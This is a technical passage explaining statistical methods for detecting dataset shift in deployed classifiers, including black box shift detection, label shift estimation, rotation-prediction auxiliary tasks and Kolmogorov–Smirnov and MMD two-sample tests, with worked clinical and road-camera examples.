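Lipton and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They split 60,000 images at random into training, reference and deployment sets of 20,000 each. Then they removed a fraction of the fives from the training and reference sets, which made fives relatively more common in the deployment set. They trained a small neural network for five passes through the training data and compared its outputs on the other two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

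For comparison, they ran a kernel two-sample test on the images and an "oracle" test on the true labels, which no operator would have in deployment. With no fives removed, BBSD's p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its false alarm rate matched the chosen significance level. With half of the fives removed, BBSD detected the shift more often than the kernel test and nearly as often as the oracle. The label shift assumption held by construction, because they removed images of one class at random and left the remaining images unchanged.

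The test had more power with better classifiers. When Lipton and colleagues removed 80% of the fives, it detected the shift much less often using a network trained for one pass through the data than using one trained for five passes. The binary example shows why. A rise in prevalence from 10% to 20% raises the flagged share by 7.5 percentage points, because sensitivity exceeds the false positive rate by 0.75. For a poor classifier with a sensitivity of 0.30 and a false positive rate of 0.20, the difference is 0.10, and the flagged share rises from 21% to 22%. With 1,000 reference patients and 400 in deployment, the chi-squared test at α = 0.05 detects the outbreak about 93% of the time with the good classifier and 7% of the time with the poor one.

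### Class predictions or full softmax outputs

Counting predicted classes discards the classifier's confidence. Suppose fog lowers the road camera's typical softmax score for a car from 0.95 to 0.60. The classifier may still label every car as a car, so the counts would stay the same.

Rabanser and colleagues therefore compared two versions of BBSD. One applies the chi-squared test to predicted classes. The other runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the softmax scores for each of the K classes and raises an alarm if any p-value falls below α/K. This Bonferroni correction keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below α. With α = 0.05, a monitor for 14 diseases, such as the one that *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes, would raise an alarm only if the p-value for at least one disease fell below 0.05/14 ≈ 0.0036.

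In simulated shifts on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the version with softmax scores detected 47% of shifts from 100 deployment images, compared with 22% for the version with predicted classes. With 10,000 images, the rates were 79% and 57%. Most of these shifts changed the images themselves, sometimes along with the class proportions, so the label shift assumption did not hold for them.

When Rabanser and colleagues changed the data only by removing images of one class, even the softmax version detected just 7% of shifts with 200 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. Some of these shifts were tiny, since removing a tenth of the images in one of ten equal classes lowers that class's share from 10% to about 9%.

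An alarm from softmax scores is harder to interpret than one from class counts, because it may mean that a class has become more common or that the classifier's confidence in it has fallen. Class counts at least show which predictions have increased. An operator can record both, but should divide α between the two tests.

### How well can the new proportions be estimated?

For more than two classes, Lipton and colleagues estimate the ratios w_j = q(y = j)/p(y = j) and bound their error. With n labelled reference examples, m deployment inputs and k classes, they prove that with high probability, once n is large enough,

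‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c/σ²) (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

Here ŵ is the estimate, c is a constant, and σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix whose entries are the joint probabilities p(ŷ = i, y = j). A small σ means that some change in the true proportions barely alters the predicted ones, and halving σ quadruples the bound. Since σ depends only on reference data, the paper suggests using it to choose between classifiers. Even for a perfect classifier, σ equals the share of the rarest class, which is a reason to collect training data with balanced classes.

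The confusion matrix has a long-standing rival, the expectation-maximisation (EM) method, which uses the softmax scores directly. It starts from the reference proportions and repeats two steps:

1. Multiply each input's score for class j by the current estimate of q(y = j)/p(y = j), then rescale the scores so that they sum to one.
2. Average the adjusted scores over the window to get a new estimate of the proportions.

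For example, if prevalence has risen from 10% to 20%, a patient's pneumonia score of 0.30 becomes 0.49. EM needs calibrated scores, meaning that about 30% of the patients who score 0.30 in the reference data have pneumonia. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) found in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that EM with calibrated scores usually beats the confusion matrix in practice, and attributed the difference to information the matrix loses by grouping inputs coarsely.

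*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) compared these methods with a new one called LEIP. LEIP counts the most confident predictions first, then works through the others in order of confidence, adjusting each to the class proportions found so far. The table shows some of the paper's CIFAR-10 results as the mean squared error of the estimated ratios, in thousandths. A typical severe shift leaves several classes almost absent, while a typical mild one leaves every class with 6% to 13% of the images.

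| Method | Severe shift, 1,000 labelled images | Severe shift, 4,000 | Mild shift, 1,000 | Mild shift, 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting predictions | 53.2 | 49.6 | 1.41 | 1.29 |
| Confusion matrix (regularised) | 6.68 | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.10 |
| EM, uncalibrated | 19.6 | 10.4 | 3.01 | 1.03 |
| EM, calibrated | 2.83 | 1.03 | 4.25 | 0.78 |
| LEIP, calibrated | 2.32 | 0.96 | 2.20 | 0.34 |

Simple counting was by far the worst method under a severe shift, but it beat every correction in the table under a mild shift with 1,000 labelled images. In the mild case, the corrections added more error from noise than they removed by reducing bias. An operator with few labelled examples should therefore hesitate to correct for a small shift, even a statistically significant one.

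Better estimates of class proportions did not reliably improve the classifier. When Zhang, Batista and Kanhere adjusted its scores to the new proportions, accuracy rose slightly under severe shift, but average recall (the share of each class that the classifier recognises, averaged across classes) fell markedly. Under milder shifts, accuracy hardly changed.

An estimate should also come with a margin of error. In the clinic example, the 95% interval for the prevalence is about 15% to 25% if we count only sampling error in the 400 deployment patients. It widens to about 14% to 26% if we also count error in the sensitivity and false positive rate, which were estimated from only 100 sick and 900 healthy patients.

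Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, handle any number of classes without inverting a matrix. They compute a confidence interval for every entry of the confusion matrix and every predicted proportion, then find the smallest and largest ratios for each class that are compatible with all of these intervals. They prove that the resulting intervals for the ratios are valid for samples of any size and never wider than those from an earlier method, which solves the equations with intervals in place of numbers. Such intervals can also be used to test for a change in a class's share, because an interval that excludes a ratio of 1 contradicts the hypothesis that the share is unchanged.

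### When the confusion matrix hides a shift

If a classifier cannot tell two classes apart, their columns in the confusion matrix are identical, so the matrix has no inverse. Inputs can then move from one class to the other without changing the predicted proportions, and BBSD with class counts cannot detect that shift.

A singular matrix can also arise less obviously. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the matrix is invertible if the classifier predicts each class more often for its own members than for those of any other class. This is true for two or three classes, but not for four:

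| Predicted class | True A | True B | True C | True D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When the four classes are equally common, the classifier predicts each one 25% of the time. If A and B rise to 40% each while C and D fall to 10% each, those prediction rates stay the same. This can't happen if the classifier's confusion matrix is invertible, which it always is when the classifier recognises more than half of every class.

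Rare classes cause a related problem, since a classifier may never predict them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked the conversations of automated transaction agents for defects. In one case it flagged nothing, so no correction could recover the true defect rate. Lipton and colleagues suggest using average softmax scores in the matrix instead of class counts, because the score for a rare class can rise without being the highest. Another option is to merge the classes that the classifier confuses and monitor their combined share.

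Even when the matrix is invertible, false positives can hide a change in how common a rare class is. Suppose a disease affects 0.1% of patients and the classifier has the sensitivity of 0.80 and false positive rate of 0.05 used above. It flags 5.08% of patients, almost all of them healthy. If the disease becomes twice as common, the classifier flags 5.15%. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take nearly 700,000 patients, even if the clinic knew the reference share exactly. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) likewise finds that the false positive rate dominates the error when the measured content is rare.

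Sometimes the corrected estimate is impossible. If the clinic's classifier flags 3% of patients, the formula gives a prevalence of −2.7%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such estimates to zero, and Lipton and colleagues do the same with negative ratios. That is reasonable for a small window, where the result may be due to chance. In a large window, a flagged share of 3% is evidence against the label shift assumption, because the share should not fall below 5% if the false positive rate is unchanged.

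### Changes that imitate or cancel label shift

Without the label shift assumption, only one direction of the argument survives:

p(x) = q(x) ⇒ p(ŷ) = q(ŷ)

If the predicted proportions have changed by more than chance would explain, the inputs have changed, whatever the type of shift. But the inputs can also change without affecting the predicted proportions, and the predicted proportions can change even when the true class proportions have not. In the table below, a new scanner alters the clinic's images in two ways, while the share of sick patients stays at 10%.

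| Situation | Prevalence | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Flagged | Sick among flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 10% | 0.80 | 0.05 | 12.5% | 64% |
| Outbreak | 20% | 0.80 | 0.05 | 20% | 80% |
| Scanner causes false positives | 10% | 0.80 | 0.133 | 20% | 40% |
| Scanner hides disease and causes false positives | 10% | 0.35 | 0.10 | 12.5% | 28% |

The outbreak and the scanner that causes false positives produce the same flagged share, so the formula gives a prevalence of 20% in both cases. When the scanner also hides disease, the classifier misses 65% of sick patients instead of 20%, but the flagged share stays the same. Softmax scores may or may not reveal this change.

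Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, tested BBSD with softmax outputs on chest X-rays, mammograms and images of the retina. It was the best of their detectors for changes in disease prevalence, but it found fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients. A pneumonia classifier's outputs may depend too little on a patient's sex for the test to detect such changes. With 250 mammography exams, BBSD found only 25% of changes in the mix of scanners. Rabanser and colleagues speculated that shifts which leave a reduced representation unchanged are "exceedingly unlikely" unless someone creates them deliberately, but the test can also miss shifts that change the outputs slightly.

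Roschewitz and colleagues also developed a way to distinguish the causes of an alarm. After an alarm, they estimate the new prevalence from the classifier's outputs and resample the reference data to match it. Then they compare the two sets of images again, using features from a network trained without disease labels. If the difference has disappeared, they attribute the alarm to prevalence. If it remains, the images themselves have changed, and they use a further BBSD test to check whether prevalence has changed as well.

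With 1,000 images, the procedure correctly identified 95% of pure prevalence shifts and 85% of shifts that combined both causes. The combined shifts may be harder because the prevalence estimate assumes that the images within each class haven't changed, and in these shifts they have. Roschewitz and colleagues warn against mistaking the cause, because correcting for prevalence when the images have changed may drastically worsen a model's calibration.

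As in the flu example, a few dozen labels would help tell the causes apart. Of 40 flagged patients, about 32 would be sick after an outbreak, but only 16 if the scanner were causing false positives. Doctors would also need to examine some unflagged patients to find out how many sick patients the classifier misses.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) states that detecting label shift requires true labels from both before and after deployment. BBSD can do without the deployment labels, but only by assuming that p(x|y) is stable.

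Recent work combines the two sources of evidence. Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, fit a model to a small labelled batch and use it to predict the labels of a larger unlabelled batch. They compare these predictions with those from datasets simulated without a shift. Under label shift, the test's false alarm guarantee holds however inaccurate the predictions are, provided that the simulated data follow the original distribution. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) takes a correction the operator has already proposed and checks it against labels as they arrive. The method can confirm that the correction fits the new data, but it does not measure the size of the shift. The paper still recommends black box shift estimation for that, if there are enough unlabelled inputs and the confusion matrix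 is far from singular.

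## Using auxiliary tasks as a warning signal

An auxiliary task such as rotation prediction gives an operator an error rate to watch when the main task has no labels. A program rotates each road image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network predicts the angle. If the network predicts angles less accurately than it did on reference data, its features probably suit the new images less well, and it may also label vehicles less accurately.

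Researchers call such tasks self-supervised. An operator can use the error on them to raise an alarm, either by averaging it over a window and comparing it with the error on reference data, or by treating it as an out-of-distribution (OOD) score for one input. The operator can also adjust the network to reduce the error before making a prediction, but this use cannot raise an alarm.

### Rotation prediction step by step

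The procedure below follows Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021), in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*.

1. **Build one network with two heads.** A shared feature extractor turns the image into features. One output layer uses them to predict the class, and another uses them to predict the angle.
2. **Train both heads together.** For an image x with label y, let R_r(x) be the image turned by angle r. The joint loss is

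   L = −log p_class(y|x) − ¼ Σ_r log p_rot(r|R_r(x))

Rotation prediction can serve as an auxiliary task for detecting dataset shift. During training, the main-task loss and the rotation loss both adjust a shared feature extractor, so the two tasks come to depend on the same features. The baseline is the share of angles the model predicts correctly when each held-out reference image is turned all four ways. Guessing gives 25%. Repeating the measurement for each deployment window makes it possible to test whether accuracy has fallen.

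Suppose rotation accuracy is 90% on 1,000 reference images and 85% on a window of 200. The answers for the four rotations of an image tend to be right or wrong together, so the test should count each image as one observation. If the share of correct answers per image has a standard deviation of 0.20 in the reference data and 0.25 in the window, the standard error of the difference is √(0.20²/1,000 + 0.25²/200) ≈ 0.019. The drop of 0.05 is 2.7 standard errors, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.004. Treating all the rotated images as independent would give 3.7 standard errors and overstate the evidence.

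Joint training requires the operator to plan the monitor before training the model. The extra task should also not harm the main one. Deng and colleagues found that the rotation head changed the classification accuracy of three networks trained on CIFAR-10 by at most 0.2 percentage points. Solving jigsaw puzzles made from the images lowered accuracy by about two points, and restoring the colours of grey images made training unstable.

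### From rotation accuracy to classification accuracy

To find out whether the two accuracies fall together, Deng and colleagues needed labelled test sets from many conditions. Few exist, so they made their own. They altered the CIFAR-10 test images in 500 ways, including noise, blur, fog and random combinations of three transformations. They did the same with everyday photographs from 12 classes of the COCO dataset, and they pasted MNIST digits onto photographic backgrounds. The labels stayed valid because the objects did not change.

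Across these test sets, the correlation between rotation accuracy and classification accuracy was 0.977 for CIFAR-10 and 0.883 for COCO. For CIFAR-100, it ranged from 0.91 to 0.95 depending on the network. They then fitted a straight line to the synthetic sets,

classification accuracy = w₁ × rotation accuracy + w₀

and used it to estimate accuracy on real test sets that the network had not seen:

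| Training data | New test set | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SVHN (house numbers) | 24.8% | 23.1% |
| MNIST | USPS (digits from post) | 53.1% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 (a re-collected test set) | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| COCO | Caltech | 90.7% | 92.6% |
| COCO | Pascal | 89.3% | 86.4% |
| COCO | ImageNet | 91.0% | 87.8% |

These errors look small for the photographs, but the differences in accuracy to be detected were also small. The CIFAR-10 network scored 94.8% on the original test set, so its accuracy fell by 6.6 points on CIFAR-10.1. The regression estimated a fall of only 2.9 points. For the three COCO test sets, the root mean squared error was 2.68 points, and guessing 89% for every set would have done about as well. Choosing 89% requires knowing the true accuracies, but the comparison shows that these three sets provide little evidence about the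 method.

Rotation also did worse than simpler signals in an independent comparison. In *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022) measured how much of the variation in test error across corrupted image sets each signal explained. Rotation accuracy explained 82% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, while average softmax confidence explained 90% and 92%. Confidence also needs no second head, so it is hard to justify using rotation as the only signal.

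Rotation may still be worth adding to confidence. Yu and colleagues compared the mistakes each signal made on CIFAR-100 and found a correlation of 0.67 between those of rotation and confidence. The mistakes of two confidence-based methods had a correlation of 0.98, so using both would add almost nothing.

### Scoring one input

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, used the rotation loss to score single images. They combined it with a measure of the classifier's confidence, the divergence between its softmax output and a uniform distribution U over the classes:

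s(x) = −KL[U ‖ p_class(·|x)] − ¼ Σ_r log p_rot(r|R_r(x))

In the paper, the first term has a plus sign. Confident predictions make the divergence large, so the term needs a minus sign for high scores to indicate unfamiliar images.

For an ordinary car, the rotation head might assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 to the four correct angles, which makes the rotation term 0.20. For a three-wheeled taxi, the probabilities might be 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, and the term rises to 1.11.

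With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the average AUROC over eight OOD datasets rose from 0.914 for the plain softmax score to 0.962. The gain was large for textures (0.879 to 0.974) and house numbers (0.919 to 0.989), and smaller for CIFAR-100 (0.872 to 0.909), whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10.

Hendrycks and colleagues also trained detectors on a single CIFAR-10 class, with the other nine as OOD data. Predicting rotations and small horizontal or vertical shifts gave an average AUROC of 0.901, compared with 0.873 for a supervised detector trained on a large collection of outliers. The rotation-and-shift method did worst on aeroplanes, at 0.775, and best on cars, at 0.969. Cars almost always have their wheels at the bottom, while an aeroplane in the sky may point in any direction.

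### Why whole-dataset benchmarks mislead

These experiments mostly treat one dataset as normal and another as OOD. Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, criticise this setup because two datasets differ in many ways unrelated to the objects in them, such as how their makers chose, cropped and resized the images. To show this, they built a detector that modelled only pixel values, using a mixture of three Gaussians for each colour channel.

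They measured average precision, which is high when a detector ranks OOD images above normal ones and so raises few false alarms. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, their crude detector scored over 96% on four of five standard OOD datasets. On the fifth, which contained many nearly uniform patches, it scored 58%.

They therefore proposed the harder test of leaving one class out of training, then trying to detect it among images of the other classes from the same dataset. With ten equally common classes, a random detector scores about 10%. The pixel detector averaged 11%.

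On this test, they used rotation only during training and kept the ordinary softmax score for detection. Any improvement therefore came from better features, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues changed both the training and the score in their experiment. The table shows average precision for held-out classes. STL-10 is a dataset similar to CIFAR-10, and the last three rows are groups of closely related ImageNet classes.

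| Images | Ordinary training | With rotation task |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 40.2% |
| STL-10 | 21.1% | 24.4% |
| Dogs | 23.9% | 24.7% |
| Cars | 21.5% | 21.7% |
| Spiders | 21.2% | 22.9% |

Predicting rotation helped most when the held-out class was a very different object, and hardly at all when it was a new kind of dog or car. A network can learn to tell which way up a beagle is without learning the features that distinguish it from a bloodhound. For cars, predicting the features of neighbouring image patches worked better, raising average precision from 19.9% to 22.2% with a smaller network.

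Better classification accuracy did not guarantee better detection. When Ahmed and Courville hid a random square near the centre of each CIFAR-10 training image, classification accuracy rose from 96.0% to 96.3%, but average precision for detection fell from 34.9% to 34.4%.

"Detecting Semantic Anomalies" concludes that detectors should flag new kinds of object and ignore changes such as a different camera or image compression. That makes sense for a tool that looks for undiscovered species. A monitor for dataset shift needs to catch both kinds of change, because a new camera can lower a model's accuracy even if every object is familiar.

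### Adapting the model instead of raising an alarm

*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses the rotation loss to correct the model. The method rotates each new image, takes a few gradient steps to reduce the rotation loss, and then predicts the class with the updated extractor. The standard version discards the update after each image. An online version keeps it and takes one step per image, so the model adapts gradually to a stream of similar inputs.

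A first-order approximation shows when this helps. If θ stands for the shared weights and η for a small step size, then

l_main(θ − η∇l_rot) ≈ l_main(θ) − η ∇l_main · ∇l_rot

A step that improves rotation prediction also lowers the main classification loss if the two gradients have a positive inner product. Sun and colleagues proved a version of this result for smooth, convex losses. Their networks do not have convex losses, but across 75 corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, the inner product and the improvement in test error had a correlation of 0.93. An operator cannot compute the inner product in deployment because ∇l_main depends on the missing label.

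On CIFAR-10.1, the error rate was 17.4% for an ordinary network, 16.7% with joint training and 15.9% with test-time training. On many severe corruptions of ImageNet, the online version more than tripled the ordinary network's accuracy. *Mixup for Test-Time Training* (2022) addresses the mismatch that arises when the extractor changes but the classification head does not. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) replaces rotation with the reconstruction of hidden parts of the image.

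Test-time training does not test whether a shift has occurred, so an operator may not notice a growing problem. The online version can also hide evidence of a shift, because it keeps reducing the loss that a monitor would track. An operator who wants both adaptation and a warning signal should compute the signal with a frozen copy of the original network.

### When the two tasks do not fail together

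Deng and colleagues suggest that the two accuracies fall together because both heads rely on features that no longer suit the images. Sharing features makes this likely, but under several kinds of shift the two accuracies do not fall together.

**Objects without a clear upright position.** Nobody can tell whether a plain ball has been turned. Suppose a shop's classifier is right for 95% of photos of balls and 95% of photos of other products, while rotation accuracy is 25% for balls and 95% for everything else. If balls rise from 10% to 30% of photos, overall rotation accuracy falls from 88% to 74%, although the classifier is still 95% accurate. Recording rotation accuracy separately for each predicted class would make the cause visible.

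In tests on video frames, Sun and colleagues found that test-time training raised accuracy for dogs from 15.5% to 22.4% but did not improve it for aeroplanes. Most of the aeroplane frames had black bars on two sides, which made the rotation angle easier to predict without using the aeroplane itself. If such bars appeared in deployment, rotation accuracy could stay high while classification got worse.

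A shift can affect only one of the two tasks. If a software update stored every photo sideways, the rotation head's predictions would be off by 90 degrees and its measured accuracy would fall close to zero, even if the classifier still worked well. If the classifier labelled a new type of van as a lorry, rotation accuracy might not fall, because the van's wheels would still be at the bottom. Like any other label-free signal, rotation accuracy cannot detect pure concept shift.

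Training on the rotation task can make the classifier less accurate on shifted data. Boonlia, Dam and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Self-Supervised Learning for Out-of-Distribution Task via Auxiliary Classifier*, trained networks on MNIST with and without the task. It raised accuracy on USPS from 60.9% to 64.8% but lowered it on house numbers from 22.3% to 19.7%. Accuracy on the original test set would not necessarily reveal such a drop.

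The regression line that predicts classification accuracy from rotation accuracy reflects the shifts in the synthetic sets used to fit it. For MNIST, those sets had new backgrounds, whereas USPS digits differ mainly in handwriting and scanning. This may explain why the line underestimated accuracy on USPS by 12 points. An operator can still treat a fall in rotation accuracy as a warning without relying on the line to estimate how much accuracy has been lost.

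### What has replaced rotation

One alternative is a contrastive task, in which the network sees two altered copies of each image and must match each copy with its partner among the other images in the batch. This avoids the problem that rotation has with objects that have no upright position. *CAME* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2023) used accuracy on this task to estimate classification accuracy, again with a straight line fitted to synthetic sets. The error was 0.5 points on CIFAR-10.1, compared with 3.7 for rotation, and 0.2 on USPS, compared with 12.4.

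The comparison is imperfect because the two methods estimated the accuracy of different classifiers. The classifier used with the contrastive method scored 80.8% on CIFAR-10.1, while the one used with the rotation method scored 88.2%. The contrastive method's error also varied from 0.5 to 2.9 points depending on the weight given to the extra task, and an operator without deployment labels cannot tell which weight will work best. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate becomes meaningless if many images belong to classes absent from training.

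The right auxiliary task depends on the kind of data. In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) built a monitor for models that predict where road users will move. The future path is not yet known, so they split the path already observed and trained an extra decoder to predict its second half from the first. They left the original model's encoder unchanged, so an operator can add the monitor to a finished model.

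The decoder's loss was useless as a warning, with an AUROC of 0.51 on a dataset with unseen cities and weather. The size of the loss gradient at the decoder's last layer worked better, with an AUROC of 0.71. It measures how strongly the internal representation would have to change to fit the path. In a driving simulator, the gradient had an AUROC of 0.96 for distinguishing safe drives through intersections from drives one second before a collision, compared with 0.64 for an autoencoder.

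De Vita and colleagues removed certain manoeuvres from a second dataset before training, and these unfamiliar manoeuvres often produced smaller gradients than the familiar ones. They suspect that training had not converged properly. A monitor that raises an alarm only for large gradients would miss such cases.

For time series, *NeuCoReClass AD* (2025) uses a network that learns its own transformations, and adds a reconstruction loss so that they keep the information in the original series. For text and code, a natural task is to predict hidden words. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) used the loss on this task to check how far fine-tuning had moved a model away from a set of short programming problems. The loss rose by about 6%, which the paper considers too small a rise to explain the model's lower success rate by itself. In this case the model had changed rather than the data,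 but a small rise is also hard to interpret when monitoring a deployed model for dataset shift.

An auxiliary loss can improve while the features get worse. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, trained image encoders without labels on synthetic pictures whose generating factors were known. In nine of ten training runs, the features abruptly lost some of their information about these factors and did not recover it. The loss kept falling, and most of the 11 label-free signals that Kakati tracked kept improving. The decline happened during training rather than after deployment, so this result does not show how often a monitor would fail.

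Some recent work uses self-supervision only to obtain features and does not monitor the auxiliary task. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) used features from DINOv2, a large image network trained without labels, to separate normal driving scenes from scenes with poor visibility or bad weather. The method reached an AUROC of 0.83 without fine-tuning DINOv2.

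## Two-sample tests on inputs and learned features

Class counts and rotation accuracy summarize a window in a few task-specific numbers. A two-sample test compares the window with the reference data more directly, using either raw inputs or features from a network. The simplest version tests one feature at a time, while kernel tests compare all features jointly.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

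Let F_p(z) be the share of reference inputs whose value on some feature is at most z, and F_q(z) the same share for the window. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between these two cumulative curves:

D = max_z |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

Suppose 20% of the road camera's reference images have a brightness of 50 or less, compared with 60% of the images in the window. The gap at 50 is 0.40, so D is at least 0.40.

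For a continuous feature, the distribution of D under the null hypothesis does not depend on the feature's own distribution, because stretching or squeezing the brightness scale leaves the gap unchanged. With n reference inputs and m deployment inputs, the test raises an alarm at significance level α when, approximately,

D > √(−½ ln(α/2)) · √((n + m)/(nm))

An operator with many features can run one KS test on each. Ten independent tests at α = 0.05 would raise at least one false alarm 40% of the time, so Rabanser and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction here too, testing each of K features at α/K. With ten features, each test uses a level of 0.005, which makes the first factor in the formula 1.73. With 100 inputs in each sample, the second factor is √(2/100) = 0.141, so the threshold is 0.245.

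| Features tested | Level for each | Gap needed, 100 inputs per sample | Gap needed, 1,000 per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.192 | 0.061 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.245 | 0.077 |
| 512 | 0.0001 | 0.315 | 0.100 |

The mean of a Gaussian feature must move by about 0.62 standard deviations to create a true gap of 0.245, and by about 0.19 to create one of 0.077. The correction is stricter than necessary when features are correlated. If all ten features were copies of one another, the overall false alarm rate would be 0.5% instead of 5%. Rabanser and colleagues accept this strictness because less conservative corrections usually require assumptions about how the tests depend on one another.

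KS tests on separate features are poor at detecting changes that affect few inputs. A change to 5% of the images can open a gap of at most 0.05, however extreme those images are. That is below the threshold even with 1,000 images per sample and a single feature. The tests also miss changes in how features relate to one another. For example, if bright images change from sharp to blurred and dark images change from blurred to sharp, the distributions of brightness and sharpness may both stay the same.

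### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all features at once. It relies on a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ)

which equals one for identical inputs and falls towards zero as they move apart. The width σ sets how quickly it falls. For reference inputs x_1, …, x_n and deployment inputs x′_1, …, x′_m, the unbiased estimate of the squared MMD is

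MMD² = 1/(n(n−1)) Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i, x_j) + 1/(m(m−1)) Σ_{i≠j} k(x′_i, x′_j) − 2/(nm) Σ_i Σ_j k(x_i, x′_j)

The first term is the average similarity between two different reference inputs, and the second is the same average for the deployment window. The third subtracts twice the average similarity between a reference input and a deployment input. The first two terms leave out each input's similarity to itself, which is always one and would make the samples look more different than they are. If the distributions are the same, the three terms cancel on average. With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical, so with enough data the test will detect any difference, including one in how features relate to each other.

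Suppose four reference images have brightness 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four deployment images have 5, 6, 7 and 8. Rabanser and colleagues set σ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample, which is 3 here. The similarity between two images is then exp(−1/3) = 0.717 if they are one unit apart, 0.264 if they are two units apart, and 0.050 if they are three units apart.

- **Within the reference data**, there are three pairs one unit apart, two pairs two units apart and one pair three units apart. The average similarity is (3 × 0.717 + 2 × 0.264 + 0.050)/6 = 0.454.
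- **Within the window**, the spacing is the same, so the average is again 0.454.
- **Across the samples**, the 16 pairs have an average similarity of 0.088.

The estimate is MMD² = 0.454 + 0.454 − 2 × 0.088 = 0.732.

### The permutation test

The distribution of MMD² under the null hypothesis depends on the data and has no simple general form, so we can use a permutation test to judge whether 0.732 is large. If nothing has shifted, the labels "reference" and "deployment" are arbitrary, and all 70 ways of dividing the eight images into a reference group of four and a deployment group of four were equally likely. Only two of them give an MMD² of 0.732 or more, the observed division and the same one with the labels swapped, so the p-value is 2/70 ≈ 0.029.

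If the images with brightness 4 and 5 traded places, the reference data would be 1, 2, 3 and 5. MMD² would drop to 0.317, and ten of the 70 divisions would give a value at least that large, so the p-value would rise to 0.14. Real samples can be divided in far too many ways to list, so software draws a few hundred or a few thousand divisions at random.

The permutation test controls the false alarm rate for samples of any size if the inputs are independent. Near-identical road images violate this condition and cause false alarms here too. Randomly dividing the images puts near-copies in both groups, so the groups look more alike than two separate stretches of traffic would.

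Computing time also limits kernel tests, which compare inputs in pairs. Two samples of 1,000 inputs contain about two million pairs, and doubling the samples quadruples that number. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues ran their kernel tests on at most 1,000 deployment images, although they ran other tests on up to 10,000.

Chatterjee and Ramdas (2025), in *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test*, remove the need for permutations. They pair each reference input with a deployment input and take the pairs in order, comparing each with all earlier ones:

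T = (1/n) Σ_{i=2}^{n} (1/i) Σ_{j<i} [k(x_i, x_j) + k(x′_i, x′_j) − k(x_i, x′_j) − k(x_j, x′_i)]

If nothing has shifted, the two members of the newest pair are equally likely to appear in either order, and swapping them reverses the sign of the pair's contribution to T. Each contribution therefore averages zero regardless of the earlier pairs, so the running sum of contributions is a martingale. T divided by an estimate of its standard deviation approximately follows a standard normal distribution. At α = 0.05, the test raises an alarm when this ratio exceeds 1.645.

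Chatterjee and Ramdas compared the martingale test with ordinary MMD using 200 permutations, on simulated data with 10 to 100 features, five of which had shifted. The martingale test had slightly less power but needed only one pass over the pairs. They also compared it with three other fast variants on pairs of digit sets, such as {2, 4, 8, 9} and {3, 4, 7, 9}. As the sets shared more digits, it lost power much more slowly than two of them. The proof of normality does not cover kernels whose width is set from the median distance, as it was in the experiments, but the simulated false alarm behaviour matched the theory.

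### A large reference set and a small window

The martingale test needs samples of equal size, but a monitor often has thousands of reference inputs and only a small window. Most methods for choosing the kernel also assume equal sizes, although the MMD formula works for unequal ones. Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics*, extend the theory to samples of any size and give a kernel-selection criterion that uses all the data, so an operator need not discard reference inputs to match the window.

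When nothing has shifted, the random error in MMD² is inversely proportional to the size of the smaller sample. The KS threshold also depends mainly on the smaller sample. With ten features and a window of 100 images, increasing the reference set from 100 to 10,000 lowers the threshold from 0.245 to 0.174, and an infinite reference set would lower it only to 0.173. Beyond a few thousand reference inputs, an operator who wants more power needs a larger window.

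### Why power falls as dimension grows

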